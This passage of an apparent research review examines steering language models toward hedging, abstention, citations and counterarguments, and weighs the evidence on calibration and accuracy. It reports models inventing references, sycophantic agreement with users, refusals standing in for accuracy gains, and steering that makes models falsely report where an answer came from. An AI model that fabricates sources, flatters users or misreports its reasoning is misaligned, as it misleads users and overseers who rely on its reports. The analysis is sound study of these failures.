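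Even average confidence is hard to control. Without steering, Llama's average confidence on TriviaQA was 48.1% in this experiment but 24.2% in a second one, which tested whether a vector built from maths problems works on other questions. Steering can't explain the difference, so something else about the set-up must. Confidence can also change abruptly as steering gets stronger. When Miao and Ungar applied the base model's vector to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, confidence fell from 87.8% to 85.8% at a strength of −0.25 and then to 39.2% at −0.50.

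An average can also hide very different effects on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which some inputs responded strongly to a vector while others did not respond or moved the wrong way. Such uneven shifts act as noise. Confidence in the earlier eyewitness example had an AUROC of 0.74. If steering added random shifts as large as the original spread to similar confidence scores, the AUROC would fall to about 0.67, even if the average moved exactly as intended.

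Miao and Ungar kept the two tasks apart because, as mentioned earlier, accuracy fell when they steered a model that was solving the problem in the same response. They give no figures for the drop.

Steering that pushes equally on every answer could still help separate right answers from wrong ones if the model abstains where its own confidence is lowest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The table shows the results per 100 questions at the two extremes of steering, with the counts of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

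| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 7.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 53.7% |
| Most cautious | 66.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 59.2% |

The cautious model made 29 fewer errors and gave 30 fewer right answers. Assuming steering did not change which answers the model would have chosen, 51% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 59% of those it gave. Treating the decision to answer as a sign of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.54. The model's abstentions therefore separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly, despite the large change in behaviour.

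Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 31B suggests why. It isolated the part of a stated-confidence vector that did not overlap with a vector for token probabilities. Steering toward low confidence along that part alone made the model abstain more, but the matching part of the stated ratings had almost no relationship with correctness. Steering of this kind can therefore make a model withhold more answers without making it better at choosing which to withhold.

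### Steering by semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues set the strength separately for each question. For a question x, it is

α(x) = clip(SU(x) − VU(x), 0, α_max)

SU is semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and VU is the doubt expressed in the model's ordinary answers. "Clip" raises a negative difference to 0 and lowers any difference above the cap to the cap. If a model's sampled answers disagree widely (SU = 0.9) but its wording is assertive (VU = 0.2), the strength is 0.7, unless the cap is lower. If VU is higher than SU, the strength is 0, so the method can add doubt to the wording but can't remove it.

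It also steers an answer only when a detector predicts an error. The detector uses the combination of SU and VU that predicted hallucinations in the previous section. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on NQ-Open. Steering adds the hedging vector to every token across a range of layers.

This design does not affect wrong answers that the model repeats every time. These answers have no semantic entropy, so the steering strength is 0 and the model stays confident.

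Ji and colleagues sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and refusals. They call a wrong answer confident if its expressed doubt is below a threshold. Their main result is that confident wrong answers became about 30% less common.

### Where the errors went

The next table gives percentages averaged over the three question sets. "Hedged errors" are wrong answers that are not confident. Ji and colleagues count every wrong answer given before steering as confident, because hedged answers were so rare.

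| Model | | Right | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 48.5 | 32.4 | 0 | 19.1 |
| | After | 46.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Before | 45.3 | 46.9 | 0 | 7.8 |
| | After | 43.4 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 35.7 | 48.1 | 0 | 16.2 |
| | After | 34.9 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Before | 64.1 | 29.7 | 0 | 6.1 |
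| | After | 62.9 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 10.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the total share of wrong answers fell by 6.7 points, from 32.4% to 25.7%, while right answers fell by 2.1 points and refusals rose by 8.8. In Mistral, wrong answers fell by 11.5 points and right answers by 1.9, while refusals rose by 13.4. In both models, the rise in refusals equals the combined fall in wrong and right answers, so refusals account for the whole fall in errors. The share of right answers fell in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

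Refusals also account for much of the main result, the drop in confident errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, with 6.7 from the net drop in wrong answers and 3.4 from wrong answers that gained a hedge. The split was similar in Mistral, with 11.5 points from fewer wrong answers and 6.3 from added hedges. In Qwen, hedges accounted for most of the reduction (8.5 of 13.5 points). Ji and colleagues wanted nuanced expressions of doubt rather than refusals, and Qwen's results come closest to that aim.

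The extra refusals replaced wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though. Before steering, 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong, so about 40% of randomly placed refusals would have replaced errors. The actual net figure was 76%. In Mistral it was 86%, compared with 51% by chance. More refusals on the harder question sets don't fully explain this, because on PopQA alone, 81% of Llama's extra refusals replaced errors, compared with 59% by chance. Accuracy on the questions the models still answered rose from 60% to 64% in Llama and from 49% to 55% in Mistral.

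Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Steering then changes Llama's score per 100 questions by

6.7c − 2.1

This is positive if c is above about 0.31, which means the trade is worthwhile when a wrong answer does at least about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. For Mistral the threshold is about 0.17. Many users would accept that trade, particularly for medical or legal questions. But a hedged answer may be a useful lead even if it is wrong, and a refusal leaves the reader with nothing to check.

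The results are harder to judge for hedges than for refusals, because Ji and colleagues don't say how many correct answers gained a hedge. They do report average expressed doubt, which for Mistral rose from 0.20 to 0.50 on incorrect responses and from 0.06 to 0.10 on correct ones. That is a large and selective change, although refusals probably account for part of the rise on incorrect responses.

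Measuring semantic entropy requires many sampled answers, so Ji and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which probes estimate the uncertainties from the question alone. This version was less accurate at directing doubt to wrong answers. On PopQA, average doubt on right answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39, but only to 0.20 with the sampled version. On TriviaQA, the correlation between expressed and internal doubt rose from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the sampled version. Confident errors still fell by only one point, from 23.3% to 22.3%, so closer agreement between a model's words and its internal uncertainty does not guarantee a better warning of errors.

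### Random vectors

To check that the hedging vector mattered, Ji and colleagues replaced it with random vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the detector and the strengths the same. The table shows the percentage of confident errors.

| Question set | Unsteered | Random vectors | Hedging vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

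Random vectors achieved more than a third of the reduction on NQ-Open and about three quarters of it on TriviaQA, but they hardly changed the wording. Average doubt in incorrect responses to NQ-Open rose from 0.37 to 0.38 with random vectors and to 0.54 with the hedging vector.

The detector probably explains how a random vector can help. It flags answers that are likely to be wrong, often because the model's samples disagree, and when they disagree, almost any disturbance may make the model switch answers. Switching to another wrong answer does no harm, and switching to a right answer or a refusal removes a confident error. The model can also switch away from a right answer, but there are fewer of those among the flagged answers. The published comparison doesn't give accuracy or refusal rates for the random vectors, so it can't show which kind of switch was more common.

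The hedging vector should therefore be compared with random vectors as well as with the unsteered model. On NQ-Open, it removed 14.0 points of confident errors relative to the unsteered model, but only 9.0 points more than random vectors did. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures were 4.3 and 1.1. The vector's direction clearly matters on two of the three question sets, but on TriviaQA most of the benefit seems to come from disturbing confidently wrong answers, which random vectors also do.

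Random directions had weaker effects in other experiments. Nikas and colleagues compared a vector for ambiguity with one for sentiment and with 20 random directions, and the control directions had minimal effects on calibration. Where steering did have an effect, it was mainly on stated confidence. The results may differ because the random vectors in Ji and colleagues' experiment acted only on answers that a detector had already flagged.

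A single random vector is also a poor control, because random directions vary in their effects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed directions from a model's activations, rather than adding them, and measured accuracy on 300 medical questions. Removing a direction linked to one type of failure lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Removing random directions raised accuracy by about 0.3 points on average across ten directions, but the worst one lowered it by 2.0 points.

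### A probe that chooses the number

Miao and Ungar's second method aims to make each stated percentage match the model's chance of being right, using the accuracy probe described earlier. They first calibrate the probe's estimates on separate validation questions. They then try steering strengths from −2 to +2 on those questions and record the average confidence each one produces. For a new question, they use these averages to find the strength that should make the model's stated confidence match the probe's estimate.

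For example, Llama's average stated confidence on maths problems was 29.3% at a steering strength of −0.50, 37.4% at −0.25, 55.1% at +0.25 and 71.4% at +0.50. If the probe gives a problem a 60% chance, a straight line between the nearest points gives a strength of about +0.33. A 30% chance gives about −0.48. Unlike Ji and colleagues' formula, this method can raise confidence as well as lower it.

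ECE fell in all three models, as did a second measure that Miao and Ungar call the Brier score. Their measure compares the average confidence on a question with the share of attempts that were right, whereas the usual Brier score compares the confidence in a single answer with 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. A model that solves a problem half the time and states 50% confidence scores 0 on their measure and 0.25 on the usual one. The table therefore lists their measure as squared error.

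| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Squared error before | Best possible with an equal shift | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

The fall in ECE alone can't show that the question-specific strengths helped, since these models were overconfident and a single downward shift would also have reduced it. Squared error is more informative because it splits into two parts:

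squared error = (average gap)² + variance of the gap

Moving every stated confidence by the same amount can lower the squared error by at most the square of the average gap between confidence and the share of attempts that were right. That gap can't be larger than the ECE, so an equal shift would have left Llama with a squared error of at least 0.084 − 0.149² = 0.062. Steering lowered it to 0.024, which means it also made confidence vary with the difficulty of the question. Mistral and Qwen also ended with lower errors than an equal shift could achieve, though Qwen's margin was tiny. Its real advantage may be larger because the table shows the best case for an equal shift.

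This improves on the model's ordinary ratings, and the information behind the improvement comes from the probe. If someone shuffled the probe's estimates among the questions, the steering would reproduce the shuffled numbers just as closely. Miao and Ungar compare their method with token probabilities, ordinary ratings and a prompting method, but not with the simplest alternative, printing the probe's estimate beside the answer. Ji and colleagues' method also has a simple alternative. Once the detector flags an answer, a program could replace it with "I don't know" or put a fixed warning in front of it.

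One reply is that a method that puts this information into words would help users even if it discovered nothing new. Users never see a probe's output, and the ordinary explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested left out useful information that the models had.

That is a good reason to use a probe's estimate, but a weaker reason to deliver it by steering. A printed percentage would also give the user the estimate, without the risk that the vector distorts the answer or that the model responds unevenly to steering. Steering would have an advantage if people understood or trusted a hedge worded into the answer better than an attached number, or if it could place doubt on one claim in a long answer. Neither experiment tested either possibility.

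The stated confidence also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, because the model rates its confidence in a separate pass, without seeing its solution. If the model solves a problem in 25 of 50 attempts, a perfect version of this method would state 50% beside all 50 solutions, and the user couldn't tell which were right. The reported confidence is also an average over 50 steered ratings, so a user who sees only one rating would get a noisier estimate.

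### Prompts that ask for caution

A prompt can also push a model toward doubt. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, asked each question five times, with instructions that ranged from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious one told the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". They then combined the responses:

confidence = μ × agreement × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five stated confidences, σ is their standard deviation, and agreement is the share of the five responses that gave the most common answer. Suppose the stated confidences are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and four of the five answers agree. Then μ is 0.72, σ is 0.19, agreement is 0.8, and the final confidence is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.79, or about 0.45.

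Neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so the result is never higher than the average rating. This suits an overconfident model. GPT-3.5's average ECE over seven benchmarks fell from 0.418 to 0.207, and GPT-4's fell from 0.233 to 0.162. But ECE rose for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without step-by-step reasoning, from 0.150 to 0.265 on business ethics questions and from 0.266 to 0.293 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several reasoning steps.

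Discrimination also improved, with GPT-4's average AUROC rising from 0.655 to 0.811 when it reasoned step by step. Much of this kind of gain probably comes from asking repeatedly rather than from the cautious wording. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues asked the same neutral question five times and measured how consistent the answers were. On five benchmarks, this raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, compared with 0.754 for SteerConf. For Llama 3, the baseline raised AUROC only from 0.565 to 0.652, while SteerConf reached 0.745, so the varied instructions may have added something there.

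One example from Zhou and colleagues is the best evidence that pushing a model toward doubt can by itself make its stated confidence more informative. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 normally gave 100% confidence to answers that were right about half the time. With the very cautious instruction alone, answers given 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those given 10% were right about 10% of the time. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a push toward hedging could lower the threshold at which graded internal doubt becomes visible. But the instruction asked for low confidence on *most* answers, so the model had to select the exceptions. Adding the same vector to every answer doesn't require that selection. The example also covers only one old model on one benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues used it to motivate their method.

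SteerConf did less well in Miao and Ungar's later comparison. On maths problems, it lowered ECE from 0.351 to 0.243 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.195 in Qwen, but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 in Llama. Squared error rose in all three models.

Many of Llama's confidence ratings were still far too high, so excessive caution can't explain its ECE of 0.463. The model's token probabilities were close to 1 and had an ECE of 0.684, so it was right on at most about 32% of the problems. Even if it had stated 0% confidence every time, its ECE would have been no higher than about 0.32.

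Both sets of results can be correct. Zhou and colleagues tested large models trained to follow instructions, while Miao and Ungar's later comparison appears to use small base models, which may largely ignore a request to be cautious. Miao and Ungar also fitted their probe and steering strengths to labelled maths problems, whereas SteerConf uses no labelled examples. Their comparison shows that a method with access to activations and training data can do much better than SteerConf on the models they tested, but cautious prompts may still work on the models Zhou and colleagues designed them for.

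Prompts can cause a similar refusal problem. *Dr. No* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that a prompt encouraging abstention made them better at declining unanswerable questions. On one of the two benchmarks, the prompt also sharply reduced accuracy on answerable questions.

### When steering changes the choice itself

Most of these experiments aimed to change what a model expressed about its answer, but steering can also change how the model chooses. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* asked models to pick between two options when neither was correct. Several models could make their choices more or less predictable when told to. The researchers then found a direction in the activations that the models used for this, and steering along it changed the spread of the choices without any instruction.

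*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified activations that track how surprising the latest piece of text is to the model. Steering toward high surprise spread out the model's predictions for the next token, and steering toward low surprise narrowed them. In Gemma 3 27B, the confidence vector also moved probability between the answer options and the option to abstain. So steering for uncertainty can change the probabilities of different answers, as well as adding words like "perhaps".

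A wider spread isn't the same as better judgement. Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and steering changes these to 70% and 30%. If the model always gives its favourite, its answers stay the same. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, accuracy falls by 20 points on questions where the favourite is right and rises by 20 points where it is wrong. With a share p of favourites right, the overall change is

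−20p + 20(1 − p) percentage points

This is negative whenever the favourite is right more than half the time. The two-option experiment can't show whether steering would do better than this, because its questions had no right answer.

The finding also makes internal uncertainty harder to measure. Semantic entropy depends on how much a model's answers vary, so a vector that makes them vary more could raise it. If the same vector adds hedges, expressed and internal doubt may rise together and appear better aligned, even if neither predicts errors any better. Measuring semantic entropy before steering avoids this problem, as does checking whether the hedged answers are wrong more often, which doesn't require semantic entropy at all.

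### Larger models and longer answers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Ji and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-70B suggests that the method still works on a larger model but has less to correct. Confident errors fell by 6.2 points, compared with 10.1 in the 8-billion-parameter version. On TriviaQA, where the larger model was already right 87.0% of the time, confident errors fell from 12.1% to 10.1%. Even before steering, the larger model's expressed doubt matched its semantic entropy more closely (an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.34).

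The experiments with Gemma included models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and they show that a confidence vector can control a larger model's behaviour. But because they measured abstention and stated ratings rather than hedges in ordinary answers, they don't show whether the vector can make those hedges more accurate.

Steering is harder to apply well to long answers. Ji and colleagues tested only answers of about a sentence, and Miao and Ungar's probe requires questions with a checkable answer. A long response may contain twenty claims, some certain and some doubtful, and a single steering strength would make the model express more doubt about all of them. Hedging the right claims would require an uncertainty estimate for each one and a steering strength that changes as the model writes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) works on individual claims, but it uses training rather than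 steering to make the model express its uncertainty.

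## Does pushing a model to cite sources or raise counterarguments make it more accurate?

Unlike a hedge, which only comments on an answer, a citation or counterargument could improve the answer itself, provided the cited document or the objection affects what the model writes next. A citation can lead to a document that contains the right answer, and a counterargument can bring up an alternative the model had not considered.

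Citations raise four separate questions. Suppose a model gives the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation and adds "according to the university's thesis catalogue".

1. Does the source exist? There may be no such catalogue.
2. Does it support the claim? The catalogue may list a different title.
3. Is the claim true? The catalogue itself may contain a mistake.
4. Did the source shape the answer? The model may have produced the title from memory and added the catalogue afterwards.

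Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* only if the source also helped cause the claim. Readers can open a source to check whether it supports a claim, but they can't tell from the text of an answer whether the source influenced it.

### References from memory

When a model has no access to documents, steering it to cite sources means it has to recall the reference as well as the claim. Recalling the reference may be harder, because the title, authors, year and identifier all have to match one real paper.

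Models rarely cite sources unless asked. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions about academic topics. When not asked for references, the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses. When asked for references, the share of their citations that matched no real work ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The request to cite produced these false references, and steering models toward citations might well do the same.

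Newer models still often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. The five models released in 2026 did this in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%. When the paper was real, the author list was wrong about half the time, usually because the model named the right first author and made up the others. The test may overstate the problem for ordinary writing, because 50 of the passages had been published with an invented reference, and some of them may have no real paper that fits.

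Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the references it gave, 21.3% were invented. If steering stopped it from declining and it invented the new references at the same rate, its overall rate would rise to about 21%. The rate would rise further if the model had been declining the requests it was least able to answer.

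As with other answers, repetition is a useful sign of accuracy. In Naser's data, about 58% of all citations were real, compared with 88.9% of those that a model repeated when given the same prompt again. Of the works that at least three models cited, 95.6% were real. But models probably repeat famous papers more than obscure ones, so keeping only repeated references would favour well-known papers over the most relevant ones.

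### Links from web search

A model that can search the web can copy a source's address instead of recalling it, but this doesn't eliminate invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems and found that 3–13% of the links they cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. The researchers counted these links as invented, though a few may have led to real pages that the archive never saved. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, whose rates of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95%, and found no consistent benefit from online search.

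Citing more sources doesn't make each one more reliable. In a second test by Rao and his co-authors, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% were dead. That is about four dead links per answer for GPT-5.1 and one for every two answers for Gemini. Because the test compared different models, it doesn't show what would happen if a single model were steered to cite more.

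Dead links are also the easiest of these failures to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Support and truth

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the sources a model cites support what it writes. SourceCheckup generates medical questions, splits each response into separate statements, and checks each statement against the cited sources. An early version covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The model that did the checking agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

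*When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the results as showing that valid links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents. Full support is hard to achieve in a long answer. If the sources have an independent 95% chance of supporting each of ten statements, they have only about a 60% chance of supporting all ten.

A claim can be false even when the cited source supports it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo and told them to rely on any relevant document, even if it conflicted with what they knew. The models almost always answered "Tokyo". Although this answer was wrong, a citation of the document would have passed the tests of existence, support and influence.

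In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) compared the accuracy of answers with valid and invalid citations. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 331 questions from an exam for gum-disease specialists and asked for an answer, a confidence rating and citations, which a specialist then checked. Answers with valid citations were not significantly more likely to be right.

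The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful relationship between valid citations and accuracy. When GPT-5 received the questions one at a time, the odds of a right answer were 1.36 times as high with a valid citation, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 4.91. If answers with bad citations were right 84% of the time, that interval would put accuracy for answers with valid ones anywhere from 66% to 96%. After the researchers accounted for question order, stated confidence significantly predicted accuracy in only one of three set-ups, although they make a more general claim in their abstract. They also didn't test the same models without asking for citations, so the experiment can't show whether the request changed the answers.

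### Did the source shape the answer?

One way to test a source's influence is to remove it and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the source probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because a model that took "Paris" from a document might still answer "Paris" from memory once the document is gone. Removing a document can also have no effect when another document contains the same fact.

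Swapping the source for one that gives a different answer is more informative. A model that relies on the document will change its answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", while one that relies on memory will still answer "Paris". The test can still mislead, because a model that would rely on a plausible document may answer from memory when the document is implausible.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) used the removal test on a small model that answered questions from ten retrieved documents. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. However, they counted a document as influential if its score reached the higher of a minimum value and the median for that question. Unless the scores are very low, this rule labels about half of the documents influential whatever their actual effect. They ran the test only on individual examples,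 so the results don't show how often citations are unfaithful in general.

To test whether citations were faithful, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases for which a model, Command R+, had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. Then they asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. This suggests that the model sometimes cites a document because its words match an answer the model already had.

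The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation under the most favourable conditions, and the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

### Steering a model to cite

When a model already has the documents, it can cite one just by adding a marker such as "[1]". The source exists, and the model can use its content with or without citing it. Steering the model toward citations can therefore make its answer more accurate only if it also makes the model use the documents better.

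The most direct evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its activations between the two runs to find the components that control citing. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document, and less on the model's representation of its answer. A model that matches names this way could cite a document that mentions the right country but doesn't support the claim.

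Van Dort and Heuss then steered the model by multiplying these components' output by a constant, which has a similar purpose to adding a vector. On simple questions, a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Across the full set of simple questions, stronger steering produced more citations of relevant documents and slightly more of irrelevant ones. Weaker steering reduced both, so the method mostly changed how readily the model cited.

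They also tried it on 6,808 harder questions that required several documents.

| Result on harder questions | Before steering | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cited exactly the required documents | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Right answer, with exactly the required documents cited | 4 answers | 124 answers |
| Right answer | 55% | 64% |

Accuracy rose by nine points, or about 600 answers, but only 120 more answers were both right and correctly cited, so most of the newly correct answers lacked a correct set of citations. The components that van Dort and Heuss amplified may also carry information from the documents that helps the model answer. Steering might instead have produced longer answers, which are more likely to contain the right words. Van Dort and Heuss report no comparison with randomly chosen components, which would help rule out a general effect of disturbing the model.

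In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), answers were more often correct when the prompt didn't ask for citations. The prompt that did ask required a citation for every factual claim, so the model may have chosen claims that were easy to cite over claims that answered the question. Van Dort and Heuss did not measure confidence, and there seems to be no study that steered a model toward citing and measured both accuracy and calibration.

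Steering can also make a model misreport its source. Afendulev and colleagues asked models whether an answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. A model stores vectors for each token it processes and uses them when it writes later tokens. Deleting or replacing the document's stored vectors after the model had answered never changed the reported source in any of four models. Replacing the vectors for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document changed it every time. The report therefore depended on information that the model had stored while answering.

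This is encouraging because such reports can have a real internal basis. But when the researchers steered two of the models along a direction in those stored vectors, they reversed at least 98.9% of the reports without changing the answers. A model that had taken "Tokyo" from the document then reported that it had relied on its own knowledge. Applying the same steering while the model was still answering sometimes changed which source it used, but this effect was weaker and depended on the prompt.

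### Detecting unsupported claims

A better approach might be to identify unsupported claims and act only on those. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a detector for such claims. They used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into features, then combined the features that best predicted unsupported answers into a score. One feature became active on unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" when the documents gave no age.

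For two Llama 2 models on two sets of answers, the detector's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90. When the researchers asked the same models to judge whether answers had support, the AUROC was close to 0.5. As with stated confidence, the activations contained information that did not appear in the models' answers. The detector didn't always work on new material. When it was trained on one collection of summaries and tested on a broader one, its AUROC was only 0.53 for the smaller model.

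Xiong and colleagues also used the detector to help Llama 2 revise its answers. Two people judged a sample of 45 answers and found unsupported content in 71% of the originals. This fell to 62% when the model received a general warning, and to 56%, or seven fewer answers than at the start, when the detector also pointed out the doubtful words. When other language models judged all 450 answers, the improvements were smaller, at about four to six percentage points. The researchers don't report what happened when the model revised without any warning, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

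The detector measures agreement with the documents rather than truth. It will probably accept "Tokyo" if the document names Tokyo, whether or not that is correct, and flag a true statement that the documents don't mention. A system could still use it to choose where to add a citation or a warning, which uniform steering can't do.

### Reasons against an answer

Counterarguments help people judge how much they know. In the 1980 paper *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In the first experiment, people who listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing rated their confidence more realistically. In the second, people chose an answer, wrote a reason for or against it, and then rated their confidence. Writing a reason against the answer improved their calibration, but writing a reason for it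 did not.

The second experiment could not make people more accurate, because they had already chosen. Likewise, a language model's counterargument can change the answer only if it comes before the answer or the model goes back and revises. Otherwise, a counterargument placed between the answer and the confidence rating can change only the rating. A model that reasons before replying may have already considered objections, and the counterargument in its reply may only restate them.

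Even an early counterargument can make a model less accurate by talking it out of a right answer. Suppose a model would otherwise be right with probability p. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that the objection corrects, and h the share of its right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)c − ph

Accuracy improves only if c/h exceeds p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 60% of the time, the objection must correct wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 90% accuracy, the ratio must exceed nine. The same test applies to *self-critique*, in which a model reviews its own answer, and to *debate*, in which copies of a model argue for different answers.

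The answers a model changes after an objection can help identify which answers are right, even if accuracy barely improves. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After an objection to each answer, it changes 6 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and 8 of those 16 become right. Accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, but 69% of the 78 answers it kept are right, compared with 36% of the 22 it changed. If the model expresses more confidence in the answers it kept, its AUROC is 0.62. Final accuracy alone would not show this benefit in a study of self-critique or debate.

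### Steering toward a skeptic

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering models toward the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. They steered with *persona vectors* from an existing library. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as the usual assistant. In the test, the model saw a user's view on a philosophical question and chose between two answers, one of which matched that view.

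The first row of the table gives the share of answers that agreed with the user, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Steering | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 84% |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Random vectors (average) | +3.0 | −1.6 |

All three roles reduced agreement, but this doesn't make the answers more accurate, since philosophers disagree about these questions. It also doesn't show that counterarguments help. The researchers measured the model's preference at the end of the prompt, so the vector changed the choice before the model had written anything.

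The roles' names also don't reliably predict their effects. In Qwen, steering away from a "Contrarian" role vector reduced sycophancy. And steering can add the language of disagreement without changing the model's choice. In one example, Gemma agreed with a user posing as John Locke. With the Skeptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but still chose the same one of the two answers.

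A model steered to disagree might also reject true statements. To check, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element." With the Skeptic and Judge vectors, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so in 13, and the other three responses were unclear. An AI reviewer graded the responses and could see which vector had produced each one. Many of the saved responses were cut off at 500 characters.

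Sixteen questions can rule out only a severe loss of accuracy. A model with a true error rate of 17% would still get all 16 right about one time in twenty. Researchers would need about 1,060 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, if each version answered different questions. The test couldn't detect an improvement, because the unsteered model also scored 16 out of 16.

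The experiment didn't measure confidence either. There seems to be no study that steered a model toward counterarguments and measured both accuracy and calibration.

### Where new information could come from

Whether a marker can improve an answer depends on what it adds and when.

| Marker | What it could add | When this would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The model's own doubt | The doubt follows the model's errors |
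| Reference from memory | A lead for the reader | The reference is real and the reader checks it |
| Citation of a supplied document | More attention to the document | Steering affects how the model uses the document as well as how often it cites |
| Source found by searching | Facts the model lacks | The search comes before the answer and finds a reliable source |
| Counterargument | An alternative the model knows but didn't consider | It comes before the answer and corrects more answers than it spoils |

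Of these behaviors, only searching can give the model facts it never learned. Steering could help if it made the model search more often, but in the experiments on citation steering, the researchers supplied the documents. The natural comparison would be a system that searches for every question without steering.

A counterargument is most likely to help when the model has the relevant knowledge but settles on an answer too quickly. It is much less likely to help with an obscure fact such as the title of Kalai's dissertation. If the model never learned the title, any alternative it proposes will probably be another guess.

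## Which methods aim at truth or calibration directly, and do they work?

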